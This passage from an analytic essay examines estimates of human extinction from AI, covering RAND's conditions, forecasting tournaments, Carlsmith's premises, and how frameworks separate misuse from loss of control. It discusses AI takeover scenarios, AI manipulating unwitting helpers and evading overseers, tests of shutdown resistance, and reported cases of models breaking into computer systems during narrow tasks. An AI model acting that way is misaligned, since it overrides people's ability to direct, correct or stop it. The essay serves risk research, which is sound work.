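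How much protection the conditions offer depends on how capable the AI is. They are a strong reason to expect an AI with roughly human abilities to fail. The third condition looks weaker against a superintelligence, which would probably also be far better than people at persuasion. The second and fourth offer more protection because they concern machines, energy and industry, which take time to build or gain control of, giving people a chance to notice.

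### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

Some governments have made public commitments relevant to the second condition. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

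These are political promises, not treaties. They don't cover all nine nuclear-armed countries, and governments have no agreed way to check each other's compliance. They also bind only governments, so by themselves they would not restrain an AI that had escaped human control. They do make governments less likely to hand over authority voluntarily under pressure to react faster than an enemy.

Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. The assembly urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races. Its warning carries moral authority but doesn't bind any government.

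The commitments to keep people in control of nuclear launches matter more for preventing a global catastrophe than for preventing extinction. RAND expected some people to survive even if an AI used every warhead in the world, so its conclusion doesn't depend on who controls launches. But human control still matters a great deal because a nuclear war might kill billions.

### Could an AI take control first?

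A month after RAND published the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on extinction risk, replied with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The Observatory mainly objects that RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone directly. It says that those who seize power by force seldom kill all the people they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

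The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' population of 9 million. The country then surrendered. Extinction by RAND's standard would require the deaths of more than 99.9999 percent of humanity. If losing control is enough to put the species at risk, an AI would need to do far less harm than RAND's calculations suggest.

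The example gives the Observatory's argument only limited support. The figure counts only deaths from a single air raid and omits the soldiers killed in the preceding days of fighting. The Dutch were also facing the army of a much larger neighbour, which had already overrun part of the country. Most important, they surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender. Germany's control also lasted only five years, because other countries were still fighting.

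An AI that controlled the whole world would have no such enemies left, so the argument is stronger than its example. Much of RAND's case rests on how hard it is to reach dispersed and isolated people during a disaster. Reaching them would be easier if the AI had centuries to act and nobody could organise against it. An AI in permanent control would also have met RAND's second condition, and probably its third, since it would no longer have to hide. The remaining questions would be whether it wanted people dead and whether it could manage without them.

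RAND could fairly answer that this replaces one problem with another, since gaining secure control of a planet with 8 billion people and nine nuclear-armed governments may also be extremely difficult. The Observatory doesn't estimate how difficult. It admits that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. That admission is honest, but it fits poorly with the post's confident title and its demand that RAND redo the analysis.

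The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three kinds of threat, and that nobody can predict what a mind much cleverer than ours would do. This is a sound objection to any claim that AI could not cause extinction at all, but a much weaker one to the conclusion about nuclear weapons. To reach that conclusion, the team assumed that the AI could use the entire existing stockpile and asked what would follow, so it didn't have to guess the AI's plan. Greater intelligence would not change the number of warheads in that stockpile or the number of people on Earth.

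The two sides are closer on some points than the titles of their articles suggest. The Observatory found the full RAND report more nuanced than Vermeer's short commentary. It pointed out that the report considers three ways AI might cause a nuclear war and treats two of them as serious risks, even though the RAND team didn't expect such a war to end the species. It also agreed with RAND's decision to study AI's capabilities rather than its goals. In its view, once AI is capable of taking control, the danger will exist whether the cause is misalignment or a malicious person.

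That last step does not follow, because an AI able to take control would still not meet RAND's first condition unless it also adopted human extinction as an objective.

The usual scenario requires nuclear and biological weapons that can kill nearly everyone, whereas in the Observatory's reply the AI needs them only to frighten people into surrendering, if it uses them at all. RAND's doubts about whether such weapons could wipe out humanity therefore don't count against the Observatory's version, which depends on whether an AI could win lasting control and would then choose to kill the people it ruled.

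## How likely people think AI-caused extinction is

Arguments and physical evidence can make each premise of the scenario more or less plausible, but they don't establish a probability. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate one from past cases. Every published figure is somebody's judgement, and estimates from people who have thought hard about the question differ by a factor of hundreds.

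### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions about the next year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, explained their reasons and revised their figures. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the Institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

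The Institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which is close to Vermeer's estimate of how many people the species would need to recover. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

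The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the AI figures from a summary the Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, and the nuclear figures from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Bridget Williams, who reported the pathogen figures, notes that only seven biology experts answered the final survey, so their estimate of 1.01 percent is a weak guide to what the field believes. Superforecasters put engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent, nearly all of their total for disease.

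Participants also forecast "catastrophes", in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 percent against 2.1), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the medians suggests that they expected roughly one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suggested that AI may have received the highest extinction forecast because it could deliberately hunt survivors. That would fit RAND's view that extinction takes continued effort after the first disaster.

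The AI forecasts cover extinction by any route, so a forecast of extinction by a superintelligence using nuclear or biological weapons should be lower. Nobody in the tournament gave that narrower forecast.

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The choice of experts may explain part of the gap. About 42 percent of them said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may not have been typical. The experts may also have lacked the right knowledge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about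 AI than most, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### A longer argument between fewer people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study with people who disagreed even more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the views of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The worried group said about 25 percent and the sceptics about 0.1 percent.

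Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the difference. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

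The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, and said how each answer would change their minds. They expected the answer to the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics said a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but they thought a yes had only about a 1 percent chance.

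The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90 percent, and the worried group put it at 88. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a broader set of outcomes that included a severe fall in population or well-being, the sceptics said 30 percent and the worried group 40. Karger infers that the two sides disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous. That probably explains part of the result, but the Institute changed the outcome as well as the period, so the answers may also be close because the broader question counted disasters that people survive.

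### What "doom" refers to

In September 2026, Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Most public estimates are less specific. Axios reported that month that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts p(doom) at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios doesn't specify the period or the kind of doom either man had in mind. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess", and LeCun has said much the same.

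Whether LeCun is right depends on what he means by doom. The superforecasters of 2022 would have agreed with him if he meant the death of a tenth of humanity, because they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause it, but they would have disagreed if he meant extinction.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent in every decade, the chance of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 0.9^7.4, or about 46 percent, so the risk by 2100 is about 54 percent. Hubinger may not expect the danger to continue at the same rate, since it might be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears. But treating his "10 percent" as equivalent to somebody else's "10 percent by 2100" would confuse two very different claims.

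Some estimates also assume that part of the scenario has already happened. Greenblatt's 25 percent is the chance of extinction if misaligned AIs seize power. Someone who thought such a takeover had a 4 percent chance could accept his figure and put the overall risk of extinction from a takeover at 1 percent.

Estimates differ widely even when people mean similar things by them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts p(doom) at 99.99 percent. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast, and compared Yampolskiy's with LeCun's. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but they disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures. The comparison covers only their interviews, but it suggests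 that they disagree about the future rather than about values.

### The newest surveys

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. According to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10 percent if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

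In 2022 the AI experts put the same outcome at 12 percent by the same year, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. There is no sign here that experts have become more worried, even though AI systems have become far more capable, but we can't conclude that they have become less worried, because the Institute asked different people a different question.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that if nothing changed, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

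This is very weak evidence about how likely extinction is, because the threshold was much lower. The summary *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm. A million people is about one in 8,000 people alive, and a large enough financial loss would count even if nobody died.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

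Forecasters can also split the question into a series of premises and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a report on power-seeking AI, for the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities up to that row.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
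| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion's worth | 65% | 14% |
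| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about 5 percent (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05). *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, and that reviewers who used the same steps got different answers.

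Carlsmith estimated the probability that people permanently lose power, which they might survive. Hadshar lists his 5 percent in a table beside forecasts of extinction, with a note that the definitions may differ. Multiplying that 5 percent by Greenblatt's 25 percent would give about a 1.3 percent chance of extinction, or at least 2.5 percent with Carlsmith's later figure. This is only an illustration, because Carlsmith and Greenblatt defined their outcomes differently and Greenblatt allowed 300 years for the deaths.

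The steps make disagreements easier to locate, because a critic who thinks 5 percent is absurd has to say which of the six probabilities is wrong, and by how much. The result is also sensitive to these probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether the right figure for any of these premises is 40 percent or 50.

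### Four chances to survive

Cappelen and colleagues divide the question up by asking what could save us. They identify four protections:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. Cappelen and his colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves everyone. If each protection has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, multiplying the four chances gives a 6.25 percent chance of destruction.

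That is close to Carlsmith's original figure, but the agreement means little. Cappelen and his colleagues consider a period of thousands of years, and their definition of destruction includes outcomes that some people survive. Their 50 percent figures are also illustrative. If each protection has only a 10 percent chance of failing, the result is 0.01 percent. The result also depends on how many protections are listed. At 50 percent each, three protections would give 12.5 percent and five would give about 3 percent.

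They argue, more ambitiously, that the risk is probably at least 5 percent because a lower figure would require too much confidence. If there is a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI ever appears, then to keep the overall risk below 5 percent, we would have to believe that safe goals or good oversight would save us at least three times in four. They call this a strong attitude, given how many problems they find with both protections. They may be right under their broad definition of destruction, which covers thousands of years. For literal extinction, a 75 percent chance of survival doesn't seem extravagant, since people could lose control permanently and still be alive.

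### Which way do the methods mislead?

Some people who worry about AI think that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises makes the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to about 11 percent, even though each step is likely.

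People are also bad at imagining that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done enormous damage while seeking power, and that nobody prevented it. Someone who pictured that world might think it much more likely that things would get worse than someone thinking about the world today. Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises also misses any case in which an AI could disempower humanity without all six being true.

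Multiplying probabilities can also make survival look unlikely. If survival required five things to go right, each with a probability of 80 percent, our chance of surviving would be 33 percent. Carlsmith's method instead makes disaster depend on several conditions, so it tends to give a low probability of disaster. Cappelen and colleagues say they chose to focus on survival partly to put the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk.

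Sceptics argue that vivid stories make disaster seem more likely than it is. Adding detail can make a story more convincing, even though it can never make the story more probable. "AI causes human extinction" must be at least as likely as "a superintelligent AI causes human extinction with nuclear weapons", because the second is one way for the first to be true. But the second is easier to picture, and people may judge probability by how easily they can picture something.

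The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. When the Institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody has shown by how much, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate several hundredfold.

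We can't tell from either criticism whether the published estimates are too high or too low. Someone might give each step in a chain of events too low a probability, but also base the chain on a story whose vividness makes it seem more likely than it is. Nobody knows which error would be larger.

### Why there is no track record

Forecasters normally find out who is reliable by comparing predictions with events, but this barely works for extinction. Nobody would be left to check if it happened, and we would learn almost nothing from survival about who was right. Suppose we start out equally confident in the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and humanity is still alive in 2100. The experts had given that result a probability of 97 percent and the superforecasters 99.62 percent. After seventy-eight years, our confidence in the experts should therefore fall only from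 50 percent to 97 ÷ (97 + 99.62), or about 49.3 percent.

The tournament's short-term questions are the closest thing to a test of its forecasts. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the results with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

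This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk. Faster progress also might not change the superforecasters' minds much. Hadshar reports that those who answered a survey after the tournament raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. That was still well below the experts' median of 6 percent on the same assumption.

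Researchers are looking for better tests. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues worked with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. More of the tournament's own questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Such answers can test forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but the sceptics and the worried group of 2023 already largely agreed about what it would be able to do by 2100. They disagreed about what such an AI would do to us, and none of the questions answered so far bears directly on that.

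## How misuse and loss of control are told apart

Most governments and AI companies prepare for AI disasters by sorting the dangers into categories, then choosing tests and safeguards for each. They usually put weapons in one category and loss of control in another, so a superintelligent AI that used weapons on its own initiative would not fit neatly into either.

### The official categories

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use. They put biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, alongside scams, manipulation and cyberattacks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliable answers. Nuclear weapons have no section of their own.

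The boundary between misuse and loss of control is not firm. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Some people might also want to remove an AI's restrictions because they have become attached to it. In all these cases, the loss of control would begin with a person's intention but still count as a malfunction.

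In July 2025 the European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code's safety rules must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

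The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks, so a risk in that category doesn't always involve a malicious person. A single list of possible causes covers all the risks and includes a model's abilities relevant to weapons, its ability to evade oversight, any tendency to seek power, and the number and motives of people who might misuse it. A company could therefore find that one ability, such as skill at deceiving people, increases several of the risks.

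OpenAI wrote one of its two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU code and a California law, and adopted the EU's four risks with few changes. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below extinction. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control thresholds exploratory.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework groups dangers by how ready the company is to test for them, not by whether a person or an AI would cause them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and keeps a separate group for dangers it understands less well or can't yet measure properly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places nuclear and radiological risks in this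 second group, together with AI that copies itself or undermines safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version in August 2026.

Anthropic separates the two dangers more clearly. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023, now version 3.4), it publishes regular assessments of catastrophic risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and a separate threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The misalignment section includes cases where someone has deliberately engineered the misalignment, although a person would then be to blame. METR's external *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) keeps the same division and does not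 cover weapons.

Google DeepMind has committed to assessing abilities that could help an AI "undermine human control", according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Google has also signed the EU code, which requires it to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and loss of control as separate risks.

How a company categorizes a risk can affect how well it prepares for it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies mostly described open research questions instead of concrete measures. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. A danger that combined two categories might therefore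 get less attention than if it clearly belonged to one.

### Three degrees of lost control

"Loss of control" can mean anything from an unauthorised purchase to human extinction. An AI that ignores one instruction qualifies under a broad reading of the EU's definition, because its user has failed to direct it reliably. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. In Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the term by examining the disasters that researchers describe.

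A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The review plotted these 12 by severity, which measures how many people a disaster affects and how badly, and persistence, which measures how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. It then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | What happens | Scenarios | Example |
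|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily stop | 0 | A coding agent deletes a database that it was told not to change |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 | An AI escalates a military conflict |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever reverse | 4 | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the $1 billion loss threshold that a 2011 US government assessment used to class a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would do about $30 billion of damage. They conclude that researchers don't usually mean small failures when they write about loss of control, and that the EU's definition shouldn't include them either.

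Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes of the graph. A very destructive event that people could stop quickly would therefore score high on persistence as well as severity.

Stix and colleagues also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to quantify. This is a serious gap, because a future in which people survived but never regained control would be permanent, like strict loss of control, without being extinction. A third of the scenarios end in extinction, but that share doesn't tell us much. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which made those scenarios more likely to pass their test of concreteness.

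The three degrees describe how bad an outcome is, and the same outcome can have different causes. Two of the eight bounded scenarios are engineered pandemics, which official reports usually discuss as misuse. Knowing the weapon used is therefore not enough to tell misuse from loss of control.

### Four borderline cases

Three questions help distinguish misuse from loss of control: who supplied the goal, who acted, and who could have stopped the harm? In simple cases of misuse, the same person is part of all three answers. In three of the four cases below, no one person is part of all three. In the fourth, the nuclear war, the leaders are part of every answer, but it is still not clearly misuse.

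| Case | Who supplied the goal? | Who acted? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person tells a capable AI to destroy humanity | The person | The AI | The developer, or the person if the AI still obeyed |
| A misaligned AI gets help from people who do not know its aim | Nobody intended it; it came from training | The helpers, guided by the AI | The helpers, if they had known |
| Leaders start a nuclear war on mistaken AI advice | The leaders | The leaders and their forces | The leaders |
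| An agent causes harm while overdoing an assigned task | A user set the task, but nobody wanted the harm | The AI | The user or developer, if they noticed in time |

Ordering an AI to destroy humanity is misuse, because a person supplied the aim. It is also loss of control only if the AI would carry on when told to stop. Nobody would then control it, and the person who gave the order would be in as much danger as everyone else.

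It is also unclear whether such an AI is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues say misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This AI does what its user wants, but presumably not what its developer wanted, and certainly not what most people want. One of RAND's four conditions for extinction is that an AI adopts extinction as an objective. The user's order would satisfy that condition even if there were no fault in the AI's training. The other three would be as hard to meet as before.

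When people unwittingly help an AI cause harm, the case counts as loss of control, even if they do much of the work, because none of them has a harmful aim. RAND expected that an AI would need to persuade people to help it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access and permissions.

The case is harder to classify if one of the helpers knows part of the truth. Suppose she thinks she is using the AI to hurt a business rival. She is misusing the AI, but the AI is also using her for a purpose she would reject, so the case involves both misuse and loss of control.

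In the case of mistaken advice, the leaders could have ignored the AI or switched it off, so they had not lost control of it in the usual sense. If they sincerely believed that they were defending their country, they were not misusing it in the usual sense either. The American, British and French governments have promised that a person will always make the decision to launch, but keeping that promise would not have prevented this war, because a person did make the decision.

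Bengio and colleagues would split this case between malfunctions and systemic risks. They treat misleading advice as a reliability problem, which is a type of malfunction, and excessive trust in AI, or automation bias, as a systemic risk to human autonomy. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Stix and colleagues include ordinary malfunctions among the possible causes of loss of control, and think such malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

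Investigators might find it very difficult to tell whether the AI had made an honest error or deceived the leaders, because the leaders would have read the same advice and made the same decision either way. If the AI had misled them to further a goal of its own, the leaders would be another example of unwitting helpers.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems while pursuing narrow tasks. Stix and colleagues would call such an event a deviation if people noticed the agent and could easily stop it before it did much damage. The same behaviour could become bounded loss of control if nobody noticed it for long enough. OpenAI defines loss of control more widely, to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole money to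 finish its task would therefore count as loss of control even if its developer could shut it down at once.

An agent that seems to be overdoing its task may be pursuing a different goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Until then, its behaviour had given no sign that it had learned the wrong goal. It can therefore be hard to tell from behaviour alone even who supplied the goal.

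### Sorting by intent or by actor

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify omnicides, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intended to kill. If nobody intended to kill anyone, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, they group it by whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intended to kill. An omnicide that fits several of these groups goes into the earliest one in that order.

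If a government meant to kill only its enemies but almost everyone died, Critch and Tsimerman would still call the omnicide intentional. They compare this with the legal rule of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them too.

The table compares Critch and Tsimerman's method with a classification by who carried out the harm, assuming that almost everyone died in each of the four cases and that the misaligned AI meant to kill.

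| Case | Who intended to kill? | Who carried out the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to destroy humanity | An individual | The AI |
| Unwitting helpers | The AI | People |
| Mistaken advice | A state | People |
| Overdone task | Nobody | The AI |

If cases are sorted by whether any human intended to kill, the order to destroy humanity belongs with the nuclear war, and the unwitting helpers belong with the overdone task. If they are sorted by who carried out the harm, the order belongs with the overdone task, and the helpers belong with the war. A statement such as "most of the danger comes from people, not AI" could therefore be true under one method and false under the other.

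Classifying by intent also splits the superintelligence scenario in two. An AI that killed people to remove a threat would belong in the AI group, because the killing would be intentional. If people died as a side effect of the AI's projects, as Yudkowsky and Soares think likely, the omnicide would be unintentional. The AI might be equally indifferent to human life in both cases.

The order of the groups also affects how many disasters are attributed to AI. Because AI comes last, a disaster counts as intentional omnicide by AI only if no human meant to kill anyone. If an AI that wanted people dead tricked a government into a war, Critch and Tsimerman would list the result under states, while someone who put AI first would list it under AI. Neither choice is wrong, because both the government and the AI intended to kill.

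One alternative is to describe each danger by several features instead of assigning it to a single group. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from people or AI, and whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful. The last feature listed here separates an AI that gives bad advice by mistake from one that skilfully evades its overseers, both of which Bengio and colleagues call malfunctions.

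This approach could describe all four borderline cases. But Chin classifies all CBRN risk the same way, as harm that people cause intentionally with the help of a capable AI. That leaves out the accidents in the EU's definition and an AI that decided to use such a weapon itself.

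## Why researchers set the scenario aside when they study misuse

Most research on AI and weapons is about people who might use AI models to cause harm, and it leaves out the superintelligence scenario without settling whether it could happen. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm. They see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level and treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility. Yet they leave "novel risks from superintelligence as future work" and prepare for AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They expect AI to improve without sudden jumps, which would give them time to extend their plans.

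Other writers reject the scenario outright. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses that year's debate about extinction as "speculative ideology". Someone could accept DeepMind's practical reasons for starting elsewhere and still disagree with this view. Most of the reasons for concentrating on misuse are practical and would hold even if the scenario were likely.

### Misuse is easier to measure

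Researchers who study misuse can measure "uplift", which is how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. They give AI to some volunteers and only the internet to others, then compare how well the two groups do on safe substitutes for the harmful task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without the leading models of mid-2025. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the main set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. When the researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a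 typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks: novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

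The two results are compatible, because solving a problem on a screen is different from making something work by hand. But lack of practical skill may not be the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the laboratory volunteers' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave them wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the laboratory result may be out of date.

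Companies can also look for misuse in their own records. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude models for biological research that worried the company. Anthropic blocked the conversations. The cases don't prove that anyone meant harm, but investigators can examine what actually happened.

Nobody can run a comparable trial with a superintelligence. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments contributed to a statement of research priorities. They judged that assessing the risk of losing control was still much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Researchers can test for some of the abilities and tendencies involved, such as whether a model resists being shut down, but these tests can't show whether a far more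 capable system would combine them successfully.

That is a good reason to expect faster progress on misuse, but it doesn't make misuse the larger danger. Even the biological tests fall far short of estimating real-world risk, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. An uplift trial measures how well volunteers complete tasks, but it can't measure how many people want to cause a catastrophe, how long they would persist, or whether somebody would stop them. The evidence on whether misuse could cause human extinction is nearly as thin as the evidence on whether superintelligence could.

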